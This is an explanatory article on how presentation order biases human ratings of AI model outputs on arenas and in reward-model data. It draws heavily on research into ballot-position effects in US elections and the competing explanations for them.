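# Presentation order effects in human comparisons of AI outputs

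## What is a presentation order effect, and where can it enter a comparison of AI outputs?

A presentation order effect is a change in how people judge a set of options caused by the order in which they encounter them. On ballots, for example, candidates listed higher can receive extra votes, and in surveys, the order of the possible answers can affect which one people choose. Much of what developers and the public believe about which AI model is better is based on people comparing two or more answers and picking one. Order can affect these judgments too, because every answer has to appear in some position, such as on the left or right, at the top or bottom, or first or fifth.

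### From prompt to vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website, now called Arena, where visitors compare answers from two AI models. A visitor types in any prompt, and the site picks two models and displays their answers side by side, without names. The visitor then votes for one. If neither stands out, the visitor can keep chatting with both models until one does, or press "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast after that do not count toward the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

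A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. The person who makes it is called a rater, whether a visitor who votes for free or a paid annotator. In Copilot Arena, a code editor plug-in introduced by Chi, Chen and colleagues in *Copilot Arena* (2025), two code suggestions appear one above the other, and the programmer votes by accepting one. In paid data collection, several people often judge the same pair. The public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used three to five raters per pair.

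In a listwise comparison, the rater ranks or scores three or more outputs to the same prompt together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Hired labelers first scored each output on its own from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as ignoring the instruction. Then they saw all four to nine outputs to that prompt at once and ranked them from best to worst, with ties allowed. The researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, so one ranking of nine outputs could yield 36 pairwise results.

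Some studies give annotators less demanding tasks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which studied how preferences differ across five countries, had annotators pick only the best of four answers. In *IndoPref*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) asked Indonesian annotators to score five answers for relevance and fluency and then name a favourite, and converted the results into pairs.

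The judgments feed public leaderboards, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers. They also feed reward models, which are neural networks that learn from human choices to score answers. Developers then train chatbots to produce answers that score high. The two uses overlap. Arena passes some of its visitors' feedback to model developers, according to Arena's *How It Works*, and LMArena, as the company called itself for a time, told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released. A tendency to favor one side of the screen could therefore affect a model's training as well as its rank.

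### Two versions of the same moment

Suppose a rater compares answers *a* and *b* to one prompt. Now imagine the same moment twice, once with *a* on the left and once with *a* on the right. The position effect is the difference between the two:

$$\text{position effect} = P(a \text{ wins} \mid a \text{ on the left}) - P(a \text{ wins} \mid a \text{ on the right})$$

The rater, the prompt and both texts are the same in the two versions, so only the order can explain a difference in the result. If raters give scores instead of votes, the effect is the difference in score between the two versions.

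Suppose *a* would win 70 percent of the time on the left and 64 percent on the right. The position effect is six percentage points. If *a* appears on each side half the time and there are no ties, the left side wins 70 percent of the comparisons with *a* on the left and 36 percent of those with *a* on the right, or 53 percent overall. The left side's share is therefore only three points above 50 percent, which is easy to misread when one analysis gives the effect and another gives the share.

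If a site put the stronger model on the left more often, the left would win more often even if position did not sway raters. A surplus of wins for the left therefore does not prove an order effect by itself.

A rater cannot judge the same pair of outputs for the first time in both orders. If the pair is shown again in reverse, the rater may remember it and the earlier verdict. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating machine translation, tested AI judges for position effects but left out its human annotators for this reason. Researchers can instead average over many comparisons in which the order was set at random or by a fixed scheme. As early as 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gave annotators outputs in shuffled sets of two or four. However, an average can miss effects that cancel out. If half the raters favor the output on the left and the other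 half favor the one on the right just as strongly, the average effect is zero even though order decided many votes.

A primacy effect favors the option presented first, and a recency effect favors the option presented last. Either can occur in surveys, depending on the task; *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites 1987 work by Krosnick and Alwin on this. With two options, a gain for the first is a loss for the last, so the average can show at most one of these effects. With three or more, the first and last options can both gain at the expense of those in the middle.

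### Screen, time and session

In a comparison of AI outputs, "first" can mean first on the screen, first in time, or first in the rater's working day.

Position on the screen is the easiest kind of order to record and the one most people have in mind, but it seldom varies alone. In Copilot Arena, programmers accept the top suggestion with Tab and the bottom one with Shift+Tab, so accepting the top one takes slightly less effort. Users may also take position as a sign of quality. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of programmers using GitHub's code assistant, describes one participant who assumed that the tool listed its best suggestions first and another who inspected the first suggestion closely and skimmed the rest. Some tasks do include a ranking. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models ranked the answers beforehand, and the human annotators had that ranking as a guide.

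The order in which a rater reads two answers can differ from the order in which they are displayed. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to track the gaze of crowd workers who chatted with two models side by side. On average, the workers moved through the left answer faster than the right. Their attention gathered on the opening words of the right answer, but on the left it drifted to the end of the first line and the start of the next ones. Individual workers often looked back and forth, and some barely read the answer at all. Webcam tracking is crude, and these are averages over irregular behaviour, but they are enough to show that we can't assume raters read the left answer first and finish it before moving to the right. Some raters may not read both answers before they vote. *RSI Arena* (2026), a four-day arena held at a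 conference and online, counted a vote only if there had been time to read both answers. After this check and some further filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained.

An order effect can also come from when each answer arrives. If a site displays text while the models are still writing it, the faster model's answer is complete first, whichever side it is on. Chi and colleagues avoided this by showing neither suggestion until both were ready, and they separately randomized which one appeared on top.

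An order effect can also come from where a task falls within a session, since raters usually judge more than one pair. The median annotator in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* made 67 comparisons, and Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that a chat can continue after a vote with a newly drawn pair of models. A rater may be tired by the fortieth pair, or may have just seen a much better answer. Both answers in a pair share the same position in the session, so that position doesn't directly favour either one, but it can change how strict the rater is.

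The best evidence on how voters' strictness changes covers months rather than hours. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) followed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. The same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, and voters did not judge a pair more harshly after seeing a strong pair in the previous battle. This evidence suggests that the sequence of tasks is more likely to distort scores than choices between two answers.

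These orders can push votes in opposite directions. If a slow model is on the left and a fast one is on the right, a rater may read the right-hand answer while the other is still appearing, then read the left. A rater who settles for the first good answer will then vote right, but one who habitually clicks left will vote left. When votes are totaled by side, these tendencies may cancel, so the total shows no effect. A rater who always reads from left to right may favor the left answer by stopping early, or the right answer because it is freshest in memory. The balance may also shift over a session if a rater who read everything at the start begins to skim.

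### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes becomes a ranking through a statistical model. Arena and many similar projects use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option *i* a strength, written β, and predicts the winner of a pair from the difference in strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

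Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so analysts can pick a convenient scale. In *What Wins a Vote?*, a study of the French government's arena Compar:IA, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) set the average rating at 1,000 and let a gap of 400 points stand for tenfold odds of winning.

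On that scale, a model rated 1,100 is 100 points above one rated 1,000. Its odds of winning are 10 to the power of 100/400, or about 1.78 to 1, so the higher-rated model should win 64 times in 100. Against a model rated 900, the gap is 200 points and the odds are about 3.16 to 1, so it should win 76 times in 100.

The formula has no term for sides, so it predicts 64 wins whether the stronger model is on the left or the right, and any votes a model gains from its position raise its estimated strength. If two equally good models were compared repeatedly with the same one always on the left, and the left won 53 percent of the votes, the fit would put them about 21 points apart. Analysts can add an order term to account for the advantage of a side. Reward models have the same problem when they use this formula, as they commonly do. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human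 feedback*, for example, the difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a labeler prefers one to the other.

### Why look at ballots?

Elections have produced data on order effects for decades, and some of it comes close to the ideal comparison, in which the same unchanged rater sees the same options in two different orders. According to an explainer the MIT Election Lab updated in October 2026, American states most often order candidates' names by lottery or by party, but some places rotate them, so different precincts vote on the same candidates on the same day with the names in different orders. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick used this rotation to study 118 Ohio races from 1992, and Jonathan Koppell and Jennifer Steen used it to study the 1998 Democratic primary in New York City. Unlike in the ideal comparison, the voters differ from precinct to precinct, but those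 differences should largely even out over many precincts and contests.

California, by contrast, stopped listing incumbents first in 1975 and began ordering candidates by a random draw of the 26 letters of the alphabet. In *Gould v. Grubb*, the state's Supreme Court held that assigning the favorable positions by ordinary alphabetical order was unconstitutional, and it required a process that gave every candidate an equal chance of being listed first. Elections therefore provide many contests in which official rotation or chance sets the order and voters make a real choice about who will govern them, a combination few laboratory studies can offer. The size of the order effect varies considerably between contests.

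A ballot is also a very different object from a pair of chatbot answers. In the Alaska Senate race of 2026 two candidates named Dan Sullivan appeared on the same ballot, one as "Sullivan, Dan S. (Registered Republican) Incumbent" and the other as "Sullivan, Daniel J. Jr." with nothing further. A voter who had not followed the race had those few words to go on, where a rater has the whole of both answers. The plain differences are these:

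| | Voter | Rater of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| In view | A name, in 30 states with a party label beside it | The full text of each answer, usually without the model's name |
| Earlier knowledge | May have known the candidates for years | Usually meets the answers for the first time |
| Options | Two, or a long list | Mostly two, sometimes four to nine |
| Ways to avoid a choice | Leave the contest blank | Often "tie" or "both are bad" |
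| Judgments per person | One in each contest on the ballot | Often dozens, sometimes in one sitting |
| Timing | All names are in print from the start | Answers may arrive at different speeds and need scrolling |
| Who gets the same order | A whole precinct or district | Possibly nobody else, if the site draws it afresh each time |
| Stake | Who holds the office | Wages for annotators, free use of the models for visitors |

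## How large are ballot-position effects?

In most elections that researchers have studied, candidates do slightly better when listed first than when listed further down. The gain is about one percentage point or less for a typical Democrat or Republican in a general election, so small that scholars have disagreed over whether it exists. It is two or three points in prominent primaries, and often five or more in contests for offices that few voters follow. Researchers have also found recency effects, but rarely.

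### Three ways to count the gain

The published figures are hard to compare because researchers measure the gain against different baselines. In the 1998 Democratic primary for New York attorney general, for example, New York City rotated the order of the four candidates' names from precinct to precinct. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen, 2004) uses this rotation to calculate each candidate's share of the vote in each position. G. Oliver Koppell, one of the candidates, won 26.3 percent where his name came first, 24.6 percent where it came second, 23.0 percent where it came third and 22.4 percent where it came fourth.

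First place was therefore worth 3.9 points compared with last place, 3.0 points compared with the average of the other three positions, or 2.2 points compared with his overall share of 24.1 percent. All three figures are correct. The Ohio and Texas studies described below use the first measure, the main California and New Hampshire estimates use the second, and Koppell and Steen use the third. When first place helps, the third is always smaller than the second, because a candidate's overall share already includes the precincts where the name came first. With *n* candidates and an even rotation, the second and third measures are related like this:

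$$\text{first minus the rest} = \frac{n}{n-1} \times (\text{first minus overall})$$

With only two candidates, the first two measures are equal and correspond to the position effect defined earlier for a pair of AI answers. The third measure is half as large, so figures from New York's two-candidate races need to be doubled before they are compared with figures from Ohio.

### General elections in Ohio and California

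Ohio's counties rotate names by precinct, moving the top name to the bottom each time. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998), Miller and Krosnick analyzed the November 1992 precinct returns from the state's three largest counties, which contain Columbus, Cleveland and Cincinnati. Counting each contest separately in each county gave them 118 races, from president down to the county courts. Order had a statistically significant effect in 57 races, or 48 percent, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. Nearly nine in ten of the significant effects favored the first name, and these gave first place an average advantage of 2.33 percentage points over last place.

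That average leaves out every race without a significant effect, so it overstates the usual gain from being listed first. In the 96 two-candidate races, about two-thirds of which were for county offices and judgeships, the significant primacy effects averaged 2.74 points, and two significant recency effects were 0.93 and 1.96 points. In the 55 races with no significant effect, about three-quarters of the differences still favored the first name, by an average of 1.14 points, and the rest favored the second name by an average of 0.74. These figures give an average gain of about 1.5 points across all 96 races.

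In the presidential race, George H. W. Bush's and Bill Clinton's vote shares each differed by no more than half a percentage point between first and last place on the ballot in all three counties, and none of the differences was significant. In the US Senate race, being listed first gained the Republican, Mike DeWine, 3.4 points and the Democrat, John Glenn, 2.3 points in the county that contains Columbus, but neither gained a detectable amount in the other two counties. Miller and Krosnick calculated that four of the 118 races could have had a different winner if every ballot had used the same order, and concluded that name order had probably done little to undermine American democracy.

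California has a longer record. It draws one random order for each election and rotates the names through its 80 assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, combined 36 general-election races and 44 primary races from 1978 to 2002, with 473 candidates in all. In general elections, they found that being listed first raised Democrats' vote share by an average of 0.05 percentage points relative to the other positions and lowered Republicans' by 0.06, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Minor-party candidates gained roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Those gains are large for such candidates, since four of the seven candidates on California's ballot in the 2000 presidential race each won less than half a percent.

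### The dispute over Democrats and Republicans

Ho and Imai were responding to a claim of a much larger effect in that presidential race. In 2003, Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy had reported that George W. Bush won about 9.5 points more in California where his name came first than where it came last, a difference large enough to decide most presidential elections. The MIT Election Lab still cites the finding, as almost 10 points, in its overview of ballot order.

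The figure is almost certainly wrong. With seven candidates and 80 districts, each name came first in only 11 or 12 districts, chosen by a single draw, and the districts where Bush came first happened to be more Republican. Ho and Imai showed this by repeating the analysis with the share of voters registered as Republicans, which ballot order could not have affected because registration came before the election. That share fell from the first position to the last in almost exactly the same way as Bush's vote. When they compared first place with all the other positions, which uses every district, Bush's advantage shrank to about one point. The same comparison showed Al Gore losing 3.6 points from being first, which is more likely due to differences between districts than to voters punishing the top name.

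They also had two statistical objections. The usual formulas for a standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, assume that each district's order is a separate draw. California makes only one draw, so those formulas can make an estimate look more certain than it is. The earlier researchers had also run a separate test for each of seven candidates. If each test has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. After corrections for both problems, only the two least popular candidates showed a significant gain.

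Krosnick and other researchers replied in *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect* (Pasek, Schneider and colleagues, 2014). They reexamined California's general elections, covering 402 candidates in 76 statewide races, and found a small primacy effect with every statistical method they used. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021), which Krosnick also co-wrote, describes the dispute with Ho and Imai more fully. It contends that Ho and Imai's data contained a substantial number of entry errors, which Pasek and colleagues corrected, and that Ho and Imai failed to adjust for how many voters in each district had registered with each party. With that adjustment, more than 93 percent of the 402 candidates did better when listed first. Bush's gain in 2000 was 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the original figure and only marginally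 significant. In 1976, Jimmy Carter gained 1.8 points and Gerald Ford gained 1.5, though Ford's gain was also only marginally significant.

Minor-party candidates, whose gains nobody disputes, can't account for all of the 93 percent. If nearly every race had one Democrat and one Republican, about 150 of the 402 candidates came from the major parties. At most 28 candidates failed to gain from being listed first. Even if all 28 were Democrats or Republicans, about four in five major-party candidates still did better when listed first. The count is good evidence of the effect's direction, but it doesn't measure its size, since a gain of a hundredth of a point counts as much as a gain of five points.

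New Hampshire is a hard test of primacy effects because its voters are unusually engaged and its general-election ballots list each party's candidates in a separate column. A small study of such ballots in Colorado in 1984 had found no tendency toward primacy, with 12 of 22 candidates doing better in first place, about as many as chance would produce. MacInnis and colleagues studied New Hampshire's general elections of 2012 and 2016 and its primaries of 2000, 2002 and 2004. The state rotates candidate order across 323 towns, city wards and unincorporated places. Their abstract reports primacy effects in 86 percent of 84 tests, but the figures in the body of the paper, 90 percent of 51 tests in primaries and 67 percent of 33 in general elections, combine to about 81 percent.

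In the 2016 presidential race, being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. Trump's estimate is just barely significant at the usual 5 percent level and Clinton's just misses it, so the true gain for either could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Across all the general-election contests, major-party candidates gained about 0.8 points on average. The researchers also reshuffled the positions 10,000 times by computer to see how often chance would produce gains as large as the real ones, and the results were nearly the same. This partly answers the complaint about standard errors, although the reshuffles appear to have assigned positions at random instead of following the state's rotation.

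Some of the study's authors had a stake in its subject. Krosnick and Miller were paid salaries by the campaign committees of two New Hampshire politicians, Peter Burling and Clifton Below, who is also an author. An expert report based on the primary data went to the state's Supreme Court, which ruled in 2006 that New Hampshire had to rotate the names. The authors have published their data and code, so others can check the figures.

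MacInnis and colleagues also calculate that rotating the names on ballots in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida would have given Clinton all three states and the presidency in 2016, if order mattered at least as much there as in New Hampshire. Trump's name came first on every ballot in the three states, which he won by 0.22, 0.76 and 1.20 points, respectively. A very small order effect would have been enough to change the result in Michigan, but Florida would have required a much larger one. The calculation applies an imprecise estimate from one small state to three others, and it can't be checked because the names weren't rotated in those states.

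The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Ho and Imai's averages for Democrats and Republicans have standard errors of about half a point, so a true average gain of up to about one point would fit their results. The 0.8-point gain in New Hampshire falls inside that range. Ho and Imai's data could rule out a large general advantage for major-party candidates but not a small one, which the later studies make likely. Individual presidential races may have had gains of one and a half to two points, but the 9.5-point estimate for Bush should be dropped.

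### Primaries

The two camps agree that first place helps in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Ho and Imai found average gains of 1.9 points for Democrats and 2.2 for Republicans in California's primaries, compared with all other positions. The gains varied widely. In the 1998 Republican primary for lieutenant governor, they estimated a gain of 11 points for the winner, Tim Leslie, and 9 for the runner-up, Richard Mountjoy, but the gain for candidates for governor in either party averaged 0.6. In seven of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from first place was significant and possibly larger than the winning margin. The average gain in New Hampshire's primaries was about 1.9 points.

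Koppell and Steen studied 79 contested races in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, from governor and US senator down to party posts in single assembly districts. In 71 of them, the first ballot position, regardless of whose name was in it, received more than an equal share of the votes. In the four statewide races, this surplus was between 1.6 and 2.3 percentage points, or about 2.4 to 3.0 points relative to the average of the other positions. The median surplus in local races was 3.6 points. Most local races had two candidates, so a surplus of that size means that a candidate did about seven points better when listed first than when listed second.

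The figures for single local races are unreliable. In one contest for district party leader, with about 3,500 votes, candidates listed first received 10.6 points less than half the vote. If chance or differences between precincts can cause a loss that large in a small race, they can also cause some of the largest gains, which reached 11.4 points. The combined results are more convincing. Across all the local races, candidates listed first received 47.9 percent of the votes, compared with 45.4 percent under an even split. This gain of 2.5 points is smaller than the median because races with more votes count for more in the combined figure, and being listed first made little difference in some of the largest, such as a Brooklyn judgeship race with about 100,000 votes.

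In seven of the 79 races, the advantage of being listed first was larger than the winning margin. In one of these, for a seat in the US House of Representatives, Anthony Weiner beat Melinda Katz by fewer than 500 of some 45,000 votes. Katz led by 3,575 to 3,282 on ballots that listed her first, and Weiner led by 3,729 to 3,110 on ballots that listed him first. Katz would probably have won if her name had been first throughout the district. Koppell and Steen therefore objected to Miller and Krosnick's reassuring conclusion, which was based only on general elections. In many places one party dominates, so its primary is the only real contest.

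This study also grew out of a lawsuit. G. Oliver Koppell, the candidate for attorney general, had unsuccessfully challenged New York State's practice of giving one candidate the top position by lottery. He is the father of one author and the father-in-law of the other.

The largest effects come from Texas, where each county draws its own order of names. *The Ballot Order Effect is Huge* (Grant, 2017) compared about 225 counties in 24 statewide primary and runoff contests from 2014, with 59 candidates. It adjusted for 16 economic, demographic, geographic and political differences between the counties. Being listed first rather than last raised a candidate's vote share by about 5.3 percentage points on average (MacInnis and colleagues' calculation from the published results), and by about 10 in some judicial races. Grant found smaller effects in prominent contests.

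Grant also found that the advantage shrinks down the list. In the four-candidate Republican primary for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, candidates gained 2.9 points from being listed first rather than last, 1.1 from being second and 0.5 from being third. In the three-candidate Democratic primary for agriculture commissioner, the gains were 4.7 points for first place and 1.9 for second. The second name therefore kept about two-fifths of the first name's advantage in these races. Order seldom decided the outcome outside primaries. Grant found one or two cases among 95 general-election contests in Wyoming.

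### Contests without party labels

Some general elections have no party labels on the ballot, which in that respect makes them the closest electoral parallel to a choice between two unnamed chatbot answers, although a rater has much more to read. Ho and Imai put the gain in such contests at three points in their abstract and two in their main text. Their party-by-party results show 1.95 points for nonpartisan candidates in general elections and 3.44 in primaries. But California's superintendent of education is the only nonpartisan office in their data, and the 1.95 apparently mixes candidates for that post with independents who ran for partisan offices. For the superintendent alone, the gain in general elections was 4.0 points, with a standard error of 0.6. That figure is a better estimate for ballots without labels, but it comes from only two races, in 1998 and 2002, with two candidates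 each.

Position effects can differ between groups of voters even within a single contest. In 1992, two races for Ohio's Supreme Court each had two candidates, listed without party labels. In the county that contains Columbus, the advantage of being listed first was 5.0 points in both races. In the county that contains Cincinnati, it was 2.9 points in one race and 4.0 in the other. Around Cleveland, it was 1.8 points in one race and not significant in the other. The candidates and election day were the same in all three places.

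Local elections are harder to summarize because few studies report the same measure. David Brockington found that candidates in Peoria, Illinois, lost about 0.7 points for each step down the ballot in municipal general elections between 1983 and 1999, and about 1.7 points a step in municipal primaries. At the general-election rate, the first of five candidates would have an advantage of nearly three points over the last. The largest set of local races comes from California, where Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) examined more than 29,000 elections between 1995 and 2021 that listed names in random order. Every group of candidates they compared gained from being listed first, and non-white candidates gained significantly more than white candidates.

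### Effect sizes by type of contest

On the rating scale introduced earlier, a position effect of two percentage points would put an AI model that was always shown first about 7 rating points above an equally good rival, and an effect of seven percentage points would put it about 24 rating points above. The effects found in the election studies span this range, and some go beyond it.

| Type of contest | Place and study | Compared with first place | Gain in percentage points |
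|---|---|---|---|
| General election, president, major parties | Ohio 1992, Miller and Krosnick | Last place | Between −0.4 and 0.5, none significant |
| General election, president, major parties | New Hampshire 2016, MacInnis and colleagues | All other places | 1.7 for Trump, 1.5 for Clinton |
| General election, statewide, major parties | California 1978–2002, Ho and Imai | All other places | About 0, but up to about 1 is possible |
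| General election, all offices studied, major parties | New Hampshire 2012 and 2016, MacInnis and colleagues | All other places | About 0.8 |
| General election, statewide, minor parties | California 1978–2002, Ho and Imai | All other places | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| General election, two-candidate races for many offices | Ohio 1992, Miller and Krosnick | Second place | About 1.5 across all races; 2.7 for significant primacy effects |
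| General election, no party labels | California 1998 and 2002, Ho and Imai | Second place | 4.0 |
| Primary, statewide, major parties | California 1978–2002, Ho and Imai | All other places | 1.9 for Democrats, 2.2 for Republicans |
| Primary, governor and Congress | New Hampshire 2000–2004, MacInnis and colleagues | All other places | About 1.9 |
| Primary, statewide | New York City 1998, Koppell and Steen | All other places | 2.4 to 3.0, converted from a surplus of 1.6 to 2.3 |
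| Primary, local | New York City 1998, Koppell and Steen | Second place, in a two-candidate race | About 7, converted from a median surplus of 3.6 |
| Primary and runoff, statewide | Texas 2014, Grant | Last place | About 5.3 on average, about 10 in some judicial races |

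## When does ballot position matter more, and why?

Ballot position matters most when voters know little about the candidates and the ballot offers no other cue, such as a party label. This is why the effect can be close to zero in a presidential race and several percentage points in a contest for an obscure judgeship. It is less clear why a lack of information should help the candidate listed first. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions about long lists, well-informed voters and the candidate listed last.

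### Five explanations

The most common explanation is satisficing, a way of choosing that Herbert Simon described in 1955. A satisficing voter reads down the list and picks the first candidate who seems good enough, without considering whether someone further down is better. If voters behave this way, early names should gain votes and the last name should not.

A closely related explanation is that voters stop reading about candidates when the benefit of considering another name no longer seems worth the effort. If so, ballot position should matter more on long lists and less for important offices, where choosing well matters more.

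Miller and Krosnick instead argue that people who have to choose tend to search their memory for reasons to pick an option rather than reasons to reject it. Voters tire as they work down a list, so they think of more reasons in favor of the early candidates. But if they dislike all the candidates and can only think of reasons against them, the same fatigue hurts the first name most and helps the last, so this explanation also allows for recency effects.

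MacInnis and colleagues point out that name order can also sway ambivalent voters, even those who have studied the candidates thoroughly and so should not be affected by any of the above. A voter who has found good reasons for and against each candidate may still be torn in the voting booth. They cite one study in which about 30 percent of the electorate had ambivalent attitudes toward the major American parties. Ambivalence could produce position effects even in presidential races with party labels.

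Finally, voters may believe that a candidate's position reflects something about the candidate. On some ballots it does, for example where officials list candidates by seniority. The effect then depends on what each voter believes, so different voters may favor different positions.

### An experiment with two invented candidates

*Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* (Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto, 2015) describes the ballot experiment closest to a pairwise comparison of AI answers. In an internet survey, 572 Americans read about the issue positions of two invented candidates for Congress and voted for one. The researchers varied the order of the names and the amount of information.

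Smith and Alonso (2017), in *I-O Outside I-O*, a research review for workplace psychologists, report that being listed first had an overall effect of 15.3 percent. The effect was 28.3 percent among participants who had little information and 1.7 percent among those who had more. If these figures are the gap in vote share between the candidates listed first and second, about 64 percent of the participants with little information voted for whichever candidate was listed first.

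The sample is large enough to show that information changes the effect, but too small to show that information removes it. If half the participants had little information and each order appeared equally often, the standard error in each half would be about six percentage points. The difference of almost 27 points between the halves would then be more than three times its standard error, but the 1.7 percent in the informed half would be compatible with anything from a ten-point loss for the first name to a 13-point gain.

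The effect was also larger among participants who felt more ambivalent about their choice, had less education (a proxy for cognitive skill) or said they had put less effort into evaluating the candidates. These results are less conclusive than the one for information because the researchers could not assign people to be ambivalent or to make an effort. People who make little effort may also care less about politics, for example. *Who Misvotes?* (Shue and Luttmer, 2006) studied an election in which Arnold Schwarzenegger and Cruz Bustamante ran, and found that minor candidates gained votes from being next to a major candidate's name on the ballot. These gains were largest in precincts with many poorly educated, low-income or young voters, among other groups. This gives some indirect support for the role of education, but the gains came from voters misreading the layout, not from a preference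 for the first name.

Being listed first also helped more when the names were side by side than when one was above the other. In the side-by-side layout, the effect was larger for left-handed participants than for right-handed ones. The first name is on the left, so this would fit a preference for the side of one's dominant hand. But if one in ten participants was left-handed, this result is based on fewer than 60 left-handed people, split across two layouts and two orders.

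The effect sizes should not be applied to real elections, because the candidates were fictional and nothing depended on the result. Of the 83,986 panel members the survey firm selected, 2,069 took part in the wider survey and 572 completed the questions for this study, so the sample was also far from a cross-section of the public. The effect can vanish even in a survey when the candidates are real. *Does name order still matter for candidates in a presidential primary poll* describes a web experiment that found no order effect, which is unsurprising if most respondents already knew the candidates.

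Being listed first gave a party no advantage in a mock election where voters had no information, even though less information may otherwise mean a larger effect. In *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, Johnson and Miles asked 720 people to choose among six meaningless, made-up parties, with each party appearing equally often in each position. The first and last parties received significantly fewer votes than those in between. Johnson and Miles conclude that people who are purely guessing use a different rule from people who have something to think about. This supports the idea that primacy comes from the search for reasons, since voters could find no reason to prefer one meaningless party over another. The result does not show how guessing voters would choose between two options, because a pair has no middle.

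### Does satisficing explain the pattern?

In *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, Meredith and Salant (2012) tested a precise prediction of satisficing about elections that fill several seats at once. They used 7,846 contested elections for city councils, school boards and college boards in California between 1995 and 2008. The state ordered the names by a random alphabet, and every voter in a contest saw the same order. Unlike most researchers, they measured who won as well as how many votes each candidate received.

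Many races had more than one winner, so even without order effects, first-listed candidates would have won 50.3 percent of the time. They actually won 55.1 percent of the time, 4.8 percentage points more, which means they won about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise have lost. Candidates in the middle of the list bore most of the loss, winning 2.5 percentage points less often than expected.

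In 3,402 races with at least two winners and two losers, the first candidate listed won 52.3 percent of the time, the second 45.4 percent and the third 43.9 percent. Satisficing would not produce the gap between the first two. In a race for two or three seats, each voter can cast as many votes as there are seats. A satisficing voter reads down the list and votes for each acceptable candidate until the votes run out. That can't happen before the second name, so the first two candidates should do equally well.

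The comparison between the second and third names also went against satisficing. A satisficing voter can run out of votes before reaching the third name in a two-seat race but not in a three-seat race, so the second candidate's lead over the third should be larger in two-seat races. The lead was 2.7 points smaller in those races, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

One possible objection is that some voters don't know they have several votes. In a 2006 school board race with three votes per person, about a quarter of the people who voted in four precincts cast only one. Meredith and Salant therefore worked out what would happen if every voter cast a single vote. Let *F* be the chance that a candidate falls short of the voter's standard. A voter chooses the first candidate with probability 1 − *F*, and reaches and chooses the second with probability *F*(1 − *F*). If nobody meets the standard,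 the voter picks the best candidate, which favors no position. The gaps between neighboring positions are then:

$$P(\text{1st}) - P(\text{2nd}) = (1-F)^2$$

$$P(\text{2nd}) - P(\text{3rd}) = F(1-F)^2$$

The gap between first and second was 6.9 points, which makes *F* about 0.74. Under a fixed standard, the next gap should be about three-quarters as large, or 5.1 points, but it was only 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3. A fixed standard can't explain why the first name had an advantage that the second hardly shared.

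Satisficing fits single-seat contests somewhat better. In the New York City primary for attorney general and the Texas primary for agriculture commissioner, described earlier, the advantage shrank gradually from first place to third instead of dropping all at once. Satisficing predicts this gradual decline, but two races are too few to show how much of the effect it explains.

### Long lists, obscure offices and qualified names

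*Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) used more than 23,000 California local elections from 1996 to 2023 to test whether voters pay more attention when doing so is easier or more worthwhile. It measured public interest in each type of office by how often people searched for it on Google. The estimated advantage of being listed first was 2.3 percentage points of the vote for the office with the least interest and slightly below zero for the office with the most. The advantage was close to zero for mayors and as high as 4 points for posts such as public finance officer.

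MacInnis and colleagues also found larger effects in less publicized New Hampshire contests, and Grant found smaller ones in prominent Texas primaries. Prominent offices differ from obscure ones in many ways, but the experiment with invented candidates varied only the information and showed a similar pattern.

Longer lists also seem to increase the effect. Meredith and Salant found that being listed first raised a candidate's vote share by about 1.5 percentage points in races with three or four candidates and by 3.4 points in races with five to nine. They caution that crowded races may differ in other ways. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the number of candidates. *Choice Overload in Crowded Primary Elections* reports one with 2,000 respondents, in which people who saw a large field spent less time on the candidates' profiles and more often chose someone from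 the first half of the ballot. *Less is more* (Cunow, Desposato and colleagues, 2021) also found that people learned less about the candidates when there were many of them.

A long list may also help the last candidate. Firoozi and Carney found no recency effect with three or four candidates, but with five or more, the last candidate received a bonus about half as large as the first candidate's. Satisficing does not predict this. The bonus is measured relative to a downward trend along the list, so the last candidate may do better than the trend predicts without doing better than average. That would fit Meredith and Salant's finding that last-listed candidates won about as often as expected. They suggest that voters may pay more attention to both ends of a list.

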